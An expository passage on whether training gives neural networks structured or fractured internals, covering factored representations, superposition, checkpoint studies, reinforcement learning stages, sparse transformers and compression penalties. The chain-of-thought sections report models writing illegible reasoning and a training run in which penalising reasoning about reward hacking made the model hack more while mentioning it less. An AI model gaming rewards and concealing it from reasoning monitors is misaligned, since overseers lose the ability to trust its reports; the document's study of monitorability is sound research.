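The clearest evidence of order comes from a much simpler setting. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial text that five independent random processes generated together. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations had its own token, so the tokens themselves didn't show that five processes had produced the text.

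To predict the next token well, a network must estimate the current state of every process. Each process takes two numbers to track, so tracking all five separately takes ten. A network that treated them as a single system would need

$$3^5-1=242$$

numbers, because it would have to allow for every combination of their states.

During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the networks' activity fell from about 100 to 11. The directions for different processes also became nearly perpendicular, so changing the estimate for one process barely affected the others. The networks were trained without weight decay, and larger networks with room for all 242 numbers gave similar results. In this case, ordinary training reached a well-structured set of solutions and showed no sign of leaving it.

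Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Because the input doesn't show which tokens are genuine, a network's estimates for the five processes become linked, and tracking the processes separately loses information. Even so, the networks' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed there when few tokens were random, but gradually expanded when more were.

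Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward dividing the world into parts, even when this makes their predictions worse. The networks may instead have learned the separate processes first because these were the strongest patterns in the data. Networks that start with small weights often learn the strongest patterns first. Under either explanation, the later expansion improved the networks' predictions by linking parts of the data that were no longer fully independent, so it was not a decay of good structure.

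The experiment examined what a network represents, but did not test whether it uses one circuit wherever a computation recurs. The results were also less clear for recurrent networks, especially large ones. Still, the experiment is a direct counterexample to the idea that gradient descent produces entangled internal structure by default.

### Three features on two neurons

Language models are harder to read than these small networks, partly because they may store more features than they have neurons. To see how such superposition works, suppose a network has to store three features on two neurons. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

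$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only feature 1 is on, the activity of the two neurons is $v_1$. To read off a feature, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. This gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ for the three features. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the right answer.

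If features 1 and 2 are on together, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are on, they cancel out and the neurons' activations are all zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

The first neuron responds to all three features, so the network looks disorganised when read one neuron at a time. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two dimensions can't contain three perpendicular directions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that superposition is a consequence of fractured and entangled circuits. But this example has a single direction for each feature, and the features overlap only because there are too few neurons.

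Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to untangle superposition. This second network describes the language model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. OpenAI has instead trained models with far fewer connections, so that there is less to untangle.

A sparse autoencoder can also make a well-structured network look fractured. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. The network needs only six directions, one for each colour and shape, but an autoencoder with enough features may learn a separate one for each of the nine combinations. Red circles, red squares and red triangles would then look like unrelated features, although the network has a single direction for red.

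The essay also argues that some knowledge may have no direction of its own. A network could follow the rule for how a knight moves in chess through many circuits, none of which represents the rule explicitly, so no choice of basis would reveal it.

### A poor basis or real duplication?

We can tell a poor choice of basis from real duplication by changing something inside a network and seeing where the effects appear. Suppose we find the direction that represents the total when a network counts pencils, then alter the activity along that direction while it counts geese. The total for geese will change if the network uses one adder for both, however widely that adder is spread over the neurons, but should stay the same if geese have a separate adder. A similar test would be to retrain the network on pencils alone and then try it on geese.

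By this standard, the bridge experiments are evidence of a shared part, because a representation from one type of problem worked in another. Elhelo and colleagues found evidence of separate parts, since impairing the model on one type of question left its performance on the others largely intact. A poor basis can't easily explain their results, because they chose components for their effects rather than for how readable they looked.

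Another useful check is to count the dimensions in which a network's activity varies, because rotation can't change that number. The patchwork counting network's activity varies in ten dimensions, and the one-adder network's varies in only one. Shai and colleagues could use this check because they knew how many dimensions a tidy solution needed, but nobody knows that number for most of what a language model does.

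### Whether different models converge

If very different models ended up with the same internals, this might suggest that training finds the natural structure of the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) called this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and argued that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on text and another on images.

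However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Wide layers can get a positive similarity score by chance, and choosing the best match among many pairs of layers (900 pairs for two 30-layer models) raises the score further. Correcting for both effects removed most of the evidence for overall convergence.

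The corrected results, as summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), still show models increasingly agreeing on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "wolf" next to "dog" but disagree about how far apart the two words are.

Even full convergence wouldn't show that the models were well structured. The usual measures ignore rotations, so they can't distinguish a network with separate neurons for $p$ and $q$ from one whose neurons represent $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$. Models that learn from similar data could also converge on similar patchworks. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge but attributes this to patterns in how people use words and images, rather than to an ideal structure behind them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that alignment between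 models is not enough to support strong conclusions about reality.

### Following models through pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, is the most direct way to find out whether language models lose structure as they train. Nikankin and colleagues did this for Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, when it could first do arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons that made up the final set of rules appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the rules that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint.

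There is no sign that Pythia first learned a general algorithm that later broke up into narrow rules. The researchers probably didn't miss one by starting at step 23,000, because the model was not yet good at arithmetic before then. A general algorithm didn't later replace the narrow rules either. In small networks that learn modular addition, further training with weight decay can replace memorised answers with a general rule, but Pythia kept adding narrow rules for another 120,000 steps.

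Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If a model stores each fact once, a fact it can use in one type of question should also be available in every other type it has learned to answer. The fact was unavailable in 47.9% of the cases where they could test this prediction. In a larger model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

Part of this may reflect weak knowledge rather than separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues counted a question type as learned once the model could reliably answer it for a quarter of the facts, so harder facts might take longer. Facts that the model first learned to state in its own words usually carried over to other question types better than facts it first learned to pick from a list of options. A single store that was still weak could cause the same pattern, because recognising an answer takes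 less knowledge than producing it.

They also tested whether the difficulty of a fact and the difficulty of a question type add up. If they do, a fact that is hard in one type of question should be about equally hard, relative to other facts, in every other type. The results didn't fit this pattern at any checkpoint, and the mismatch grew during training until it explained 23% of the variation in the final model's scores. Of all the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing a drift towards fracture. However, the scores are based on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. As the model masters the easier question types, the probabilities for different facts bunch together near that limit, which can create a mismatch even if the model stores each fact only once.

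Sheppard and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of training data might explain the conflicting evidence, because well-covered topics become unified while sparsely covered ones remain fractured. They cite Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that language models memorise their data until there is more than a model of their size can store, and only then begin to generalise. But the facts for which Elhelo and colleagues found separate components were mostly well known, since the models had to give them correctly in every type of question. Good coverage was therefore not enough to make a model retrieve them all by one route. It may do more to unify a skill such as addition, where a single rule can replace thousands of separate answers, than a fact such as the capital of France, which a model has to memorise in any case.

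## Reinforcement learning: simple policies first, and reasoning that can lose legibility

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions instead of from examples of the right answer. It can spend a long time using simple rules that work only some of the time. In a small grid game, networks kept becoming simpler internally after they had learned the best behaviour, although one test still showed an irregularity. Language models trained with rewards also write out reasoning that people can read. Rewarding correct answers doesn't keep that reasoning readable, and penalising a model for what its reasoning mentions can make the reasoning less informative.

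### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) also determines which situations it learns from. A mouse that always walks up and left will never find cheese below it, so it never receives a reward for walking down. Labelled examples would include the right move for that position whatever the network did.

A reward may also give little information about how to reach a good result. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, makes each action in an episode more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the mouse wanders and then finds the cheese, the wandering becomes more likely too. Better routes become more likely than wandering only because they lead to more reward on average.

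### The mouse and the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Each network sees the whole grid and gives a probability for each of four moves. If the mouse reaches the cheese on move $T$, the reward is $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.98$, reaching it in ten moves earns 0.83. Running out of time earns nothing.

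In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible starting positions, so the researchers could calculate a policy's average reward exactly. They measured performance by regret,

$$G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the average reward with weights $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the best possible average.

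### Which policies the theory favours

Elliott and colleagues extended singular learning theory, which uses the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ to measure complexity, from labelled examples to rewards. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, for which

$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

Here $\varphi(w)$ is the probability before training and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret from $n$ episodes. Since earlier policies produced those episodes, the learner has to reweight them. For example, if an episode has two moves, and the old policy chose each with probability 0.5 while the policy being evaluated would choose each with probability 0.8, the episode gets a weight of $(0.8/0.5)^2=2.56$.

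The theorem shows that, for large $n$, the probability of a region around a good solution depends mainly on

$$F_n=nG+\lambda\ln n.$$

The learner favours the region with the lowest $F_n$. Regret is multiplied by $n$ and complexity only by its logarithm, so complexity matters most when there are few episodes. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.3 and $\lambda=10$, while a better one has a regret of 0.1 and $\lambda=30$:

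| Episodes | $F_n$ for the simple policy | $F_n$ for the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 113 | 179 |
| 650 | 260 | 259 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 428 |

The learner switches from the simple policy to the better one at about 650 episodes. In general, the switch comes when $n/\ln n$ equals the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues therefore predicted that ordinary training would move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

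The theorem requires that no single episode, however lucky, can do better than the best policy's average from the same starting position. This is true of the grid, where moves have fixed effects, but not of most environments with an element of chance. For policies that are only locally the best, such as the simple ones early in training, the theorem also needs a technical condition that someone has to check case by case. As with labelled examples, nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner, so the prediction needed to be tested experimentally.

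### Three stages of training

The networks did learn in stages. Elliott and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in 25 networks trained with the same settings:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimate of $\lambda$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
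| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell sharply and the estimate of $\lambda$ rose sharply at each transition, as predicted. The researchers chose these settings because they produced all three stages most often. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the cheese in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, the networks skipped the second stage.

When $\gamma$ is closer to 1, wasted moves reduce the return less, so heading straight for the corner has less of an advantage over wandering towards it. This is consistent with the timing of the second stage, which starts at about 740 training steps for $\gamma=0.97$ and 990 for $\gamma=0.98$, according to a formula that the researchers fitted to their results.

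There is a simpler explanation for why the second stage lasts so long. The corner policy finds the cheese in every corner episode and about 29% of the others, or 57.5% of episodes overall. In the remaining episodes it earns no reward, and with this version of REINFORCE an episode without reward doesn't change the weights, so the network can't learn to go anywhere other than the corner until a stray move reaches the cheese. Zhang and colleagues' account, in which networks start using units one at a time, would also predict plateaus followed by sudden improvement. The experiment supports the theory's prediction but doesn't rule out these other causes.

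The early stages fit Freeborn's suggestion that training finds rules that cover many cases before it finds one that covers them all. However, the rise in $\lambda$ is a comparison between policies that behave differently, so it doesn't show whether the final network uses one rule for every direction or several.

Stopping training too early, or training on too narrow a range of episodes, can leave a network with the wrong rule. Networks trained only on episodes with cheese in the corner kept going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that more serious failures in AI systems could arise in the same way, if an unwanted policy is so much simpler than the intended one that its simplicity outweighs its higher regret.

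### Changes that behaviour does not show

The final stage is more informative about structure, because the behaviour stays almost the same while the weights keep changing. In every run, the estimate of $\lambda$ gradually fell after the network learned to go straight to the cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, looked for the cause.

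A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part of a network responds when one starting position becomes slightly more common. If position $s$ takes up an extra share $h$ of the episodes, the susceptibility of part $C$ is

$$\chi_C(s)\propto\frac{d\lambda_C}{dh},$$

where $\lambda_C$ is the learning coefficient when only the weights in $C$ can vary. Two positions with very different susceptibilities probably make different demands on that part of the network. The researchers estimated them for six parts of the network and every starting position.

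In the first stage, the policy ignores the cheese, but the susceptibilities already separate positions where it could reach the cheese from those where it couldn't. Elliott and colleagues call this a latent geometric "understanding" of the grid. A more modest reading is that positions that never earn a reward have little effect on regret, so making them more common changes little.

They also found a few unusual positions in the first stage. In these, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner, or the mouse starts in the left column and the cheese is just to the right of the corner. A mouse heading for the corner ends up one stray move away from the cheese. Removing these positions, about 20 out of 14,520, reduced the share of networks that reached the final stage from 91% to 67%. Removing the matching positions in the opposite corner had no significant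 effect. The measurement therefore identified training data that mattered for a later change in behaviour.

At the start of the final stage, the positions formed two clusters. One contained positions where the cheese was above the mouse, to its left, or both, which the corner policy already handled, and the other contained the rest. The researchers suggest that the network had kept a simple procedure for the first group and added a more complex one for the second. It would then be using two procedures instead of one, even though the mouse took a shortest path from every position.

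The clusters then began to merge. In ten networks, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average during the final stage, and the distance between the clusters also fell. If the clusters do reflect separate procedures, then after training had found the best policy, it moved from those procedures towards a single rule instead of drifting out of the well-structured subset.

Other results make this explanation less certain. Some networks trained with different settings skipped the corner stage, so they had no corner policy to inherit. Their clusters were less distinct at the end of training than those of the other networks, but most of the difference came from how long each network had spent in the final stage. After 6,000 steps in that stage, the two groups did not differ significantly.

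Clusters also appeared when the cheese was equally likely to be in any cell. Of 101 such networks, 79% favoured one or two of the four straight-line directions early on, although all four are equivalent in the task. The favoured directions varied between networks and depended mostly on the random starting weights. In Nordenfors and colleagues' experiments, training could preserve a symmetry present at the start, but here the starting weights had no such symmetry, and learning a symmetric task didn't immediately produce it.

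To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers tried to steer the networks away from the cheese. They recorded a layer's activity before and after moving the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, then added a multiple of the difference until the network stopped choosing the move towards the cheese. The directions identified using the susceptibilities required a larger change to the activity. In one late layer, this was true of 76% of the networks tested.

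By the end of training, only 2 of 97 networks still had directions that stood out in their susceptibilities, but the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer. The networks had become simpler by several measures without becoming fully symmetric. Elliott and colleagues can't tell whether the separate procedures merged or whether all the differences became too small to detect.

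### Reasoning as part of the policy

For a language model, each action is the choice of the next piece of text. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. This text is part of the policy's behaviour and also an input to the rest of the computation, because each choice depends on the text so far. Training that rewards only the final answer reinforces whatever text tends to come before a correct answer, whether or not people can follow it.

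An early example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an existing language model by rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages.

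For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with a small set of readable examples and added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The drop in performance suggests that switching languages sometimes helped the model, or at least that the extra reward competed with the accuracy reward. We can't tell from this whether the underlying computation was disordered, since a bilingual mathematician could mix languages in rough notes and still use one method throughout.

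### How readable later models are

Other models also mixed languages, and other kinds of unreadable text appeared too. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor AI judges could follow, then gave readable answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning.

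When Jose allowed models to use only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seem to have contributed to the answers. But across repeated attempts at the same question, the readability of the reasoning was not correlated with whether the answer was correct. Some of the unreadable text may therefore have been a harmless by-product of training.

Rates like these depend on what counts as readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several definitions from earlier work. Under one, reasoning is legible if a person can read and follow it, with an AI judge standing in for the person. Under another, it is legible if a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. Reasoning can meet the first definition and fail the second if each line makes sense but it leaves out steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

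A model's written reasoning can also stay clear while the model does less of its thinking there. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued that reading models' reasoning was a useful but imperfect way to spot intended misbehaviour. It warned that this opportunity was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

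OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. Models that predicted text better were better at this, and some changes to the architecture also improved it. The second is controlling what the written reasoning looks like, an ability that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

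The trend isn't uniform across companies or generations. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) noted that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning than any current model on one benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Penalising the words

When a model writes about doing something we don't want it to do, an obvious response is to penalise that writing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects of doing this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

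| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen an apparent improvement, with hacks falling from 89 to 80, even though the total had risen.

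In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the other run, though it comes from one small run. At the end, the model's reasoning still mentioned its hacks in nearly two thirds of cases.

A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Both lower the penalty equally, and the second may require a smaller change to the weights. The same problem arises with any loss that depends only on a network's outputs. Written reasoning becomes one of those outputs once training scores it, even though it appears to show the network's internal computation.

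Controlling the text constrains the computation when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. Requiring those steps to be in English then affects how the model works, which may be why DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced its model's performance. The constraint weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Constraints on the weights don't depend on what a model writes, but they have drawbacks too.

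## Training with constraints that favour structure

When researchers force nearly all of a language model's weights to be zero, it does simple tasks with much smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same loss. Rewarding a network for internal activity that a second network can compress also makes its internals more regular, and on one arithmetic task it cut the number of training steps about twelvefold. Gradient descent can therefore reach better-structured solutions when training favours them. The evidence is weaker that ordinary training misses well-structured solutions of equal quality, because forcing weights to zero also raises the loss.

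### What a constraint can prove

We can test whether ordinary training fails to find well-structured solutions by training the same network with and without a constraint that favours structure. If the constrained network is better structured and performs equally well, a well-structured solution was available and ordinary training did not find it. If it is better structured but performs worse, ordinary training may have reached a different solution simply because the structured one has a higher loss.

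The butterfly networks that Sheppard and colleagues trained come close to meeting this standard, since the more regular networks produced almost the same picture as the ordinary ones. But the added regularity made the butterfly's small body slightly less accurate.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's sparse language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first, then gradually reduced the fraction kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero.

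In the simple examples from earlier sections, a tight limit on the number of non-zero weights should favour good structure. The one-adder network needs far fewer non-zero weights than the patchwork. A network that outputs $p$ and $q$ needs four non-zero weights if each value has its own neuron, but eight if both neurons mix the two values.

To see how the models worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it alone. A node was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the channels that connect the layers. They gave each node an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. They held the nodes that were off at their average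 activity over the training text.

The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers also froze only the nodes in the circuit and left everything else running. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string must end with the same kind of quotation mark it starts with, single or double. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the right closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections.

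Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head at the end of the text scores each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the tokens' values. The first neuron supplies the scores and the second supplies the values.

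Suppose there are 20 tokens, and the opening mark scores 8 while the others score 0. The opening mark's share is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+19}\approx 0.994.$$

If the head assigns a value of 1 to a double quotation mark, −1 to a single one and 0 to all other tokens, it outputs about 0.99 or −0.99. The model then chooses the matching mark. The same rule works for any text between the marks.

Another circuit is just as readable but uses a flawed method. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far instead of counting the brackets that are still open. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors, and such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar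 ability. Sparse training made the flaw easy to find but did not make the model count brackets properly.

### Smaller circuits and a higher loss

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. The experiment on cause and effect calls for a slightly different comparison, between the same wide network trained with and without the constraint. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. The sparse solution was also available to the wide network under ordinary training, but without the constraint that network should have reached a lower loss.

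Widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved the trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. But it was difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and so gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix.

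Counting connections also makes sparse models look simpler almost automatically. If every node has fewer connections, a circuit will have fewer connections even when it needs just as many nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found this in image transformers whose weights were pruned after training. Pruning made the wiring more modular, and in one model it left the circuits with 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights. But in the main experiments, circuits that had used 7.3% of the attention heads and neurons before pruning used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more afterwards.

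Models that are sparse during training do better on this test. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories, and measured circuit size by the number of nodes. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, only two sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

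### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori also found that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. One test used prompts such as "when rita went to the woods," and set a nonsensical target for the next word, which was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced these words with more than 95% accuracy, although nothing in the training text would have taught the model to do so. The circuit for choosing between "she" and "he" had about ten nodes. Because the search can switch off any part of a large network, it has many ways to produce the target answers.

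In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences that named one man and one woman, and 77 runs found an accurate circuit. Many of these circuits had learned to choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model could not have been using that rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender.

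Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average activity, and suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results also concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. But they mean we can't judge how well structured a model is from the size of its circuits alone, even if the circuits look sensible.

### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can test single weights without choosing a task in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most in a large sample of text. An AI model read those passages and proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from".

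To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. They then repeated the test on text the model had not seen.

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
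|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. A conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, in line with the single new sample. The ten-sample figures are more reliable because many weights in the dense models passed only by chance.

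Sparse models have a clear advantage, but part of it may come from how much each weight matters. A sparse model has fewer non-zero weights, so removing one often does more damage, which makes its role easier to detect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models still did better in comparisons between weights with effects of similar size. They consider their figures a lower bound because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning. Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in either sparse model had no reliable short description.

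A weight can pass this test without belonging to a well-structured network. In the patchwork counting network, almost every weight in the stationery neuron matters only when the stationery switch is on, so those weights would get perfect scores. The one-adder network's four weights matter for almost every input, so no rule that applies to half the inputs or fewer could describe them. The test would rank the patchwork above the single adder.

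Something similar may be true of the sparse models. Most of the successful rules picked out particular tokens. One neuron responded to numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights had different rules, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. These weights are easier to read than those of a dense model, but they may still amount to a collection of narrow rules.

### Rewarding activity that compresses

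Sheppard and colleagues leave the weights alone and put pressure on the network's activity instead. They add a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder: it squeezes a long list of numbers through a narrow middle layer, often only two neurons wide, and tries to reconstruct the original list. The main network's loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{rec}},$$

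where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the autoencoder's average squared error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. The main network can lower its loss by making its activity easier to reconstruct. It can't do so by making all its activity weaker, because the researchers rescale the activity first.

The two networks are trained alternately. If the autoencoder were trained on all the activity, it might learn to reconstruct even the most irregular parts and stop discouraging them. The researchers therefore train it only on the activity that it already reconstructs best, eventually the best 10% in the arithmetic experiments. The main network has to make the rest easier to reconstruct.

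Each list can contain one neuron's activity across the examples or one layer's activity on a single example. The same method works for attention, where the numbers measure how much one token draws on another.

The main numerical test was division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. For example, $1/2=49$, because $2\times49=98$, which is one more than 97. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems, then counted the training steps until it got at least 99% of the other half right. They ran each version with eight random seeds. The table shows the median number of steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

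| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| One attention connection, across all problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention, on one problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| One neuron, across all problems | 48,000 (7) | No median (1) |
| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

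The fastest version took about a twelfth as many steps as training with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it was about 114 times as fast as the unconstrained network, but two of the eight runs never generalised. Constraints other than weight decay can therefore also move a network from memorised answers to a general rule.

This is strong evidence that the added pressure helps training reach general solutions sooner. The unconstrained networks also found such solutions eventually, so the pressure wasn't necessary. The twelvefold figure also depends on the weight decay of 0.03, which Sheppard and colleagues chose so that the ordinary network would take about 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have closed much of the gap, as it greatly shortened training in Xu's experiments with modular addition.

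A control experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from training the autoencoder and part simply from its narrow middle layer, which forces activity into fewer dimensions. When the researchers froze an autoencoder at its random starting weights, compressing a layer's neurons still reduced the median to 41,000 steps, compared with 31,000 for the trained autoencoder. When they compressed a layer's attention instead, the frozen version took 33,000 steps and the trained one 13,000.

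### What the autoencoder costs

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it. We can estimate it from the sizes of the networks. An autoencoder that takes in one number for each of the 9,312 problems has about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer. But it processes only 40 attention connections at each step, so it needs perhaps a tenth as many multiplications as the transformer. Most of the twelvefold saving should therefore remain.

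The version that compresses each neuron across all problems has 1,024 neurons to process and needs about twice as many multiplications as the transformer. It would roughly triple the work in each step while halving the number of steps, so training would take more computation overall.

These versions can't scale to a language model because the autoencoder needs an input for every possible problem. Compressing one layer at a time avoids this, since the autoencoder only has to be as wide as the layer. But this version currently requires each position in the text to have a fixed role, as in an equation.

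The method is also sensitive to its settings, which the researchers chose by trial and error. In the picture experiments, some random seeds gave poor internal structure, and some combinations of seed and settings produced networks that couldn't draw the butterfly properly.

### Does compressible mean well structured?

Compression favours regularity, which is only part of good structure. In the networks that output two quantities, $p$ and $q$, every neuron computes some mixture $\alpha p+\beta q$. After rescaling, a single angle describes the mixture, so the autoencoder can reconstruct a neuron that combines $p$ and $q$ as easily as one that computes only one of them. It therefore does not favour networks that keep $p$ and $q$ in separate neurons.

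The patchwork counting network is compressible too. Only one of its ten neurons is active at a time, so the index of the active neuron and the total are enough to describe the whole layer. An autoencoder with two neurons in the middle could in principle perfectly reconstruct the activations of both the patchwork and the single adder.

Duplicate neurons are even easier to reconstruct, since an autoencoder that can reconstruct one can reconstruct any number of copies. This may be why one of the constrained butterfly networks had many redundant neurons with regular patterns. Another had many neurons that each repeated the butterfly's main shape. Both were much less chaotic than the ordinary network, but neither clearly represented each concept once.

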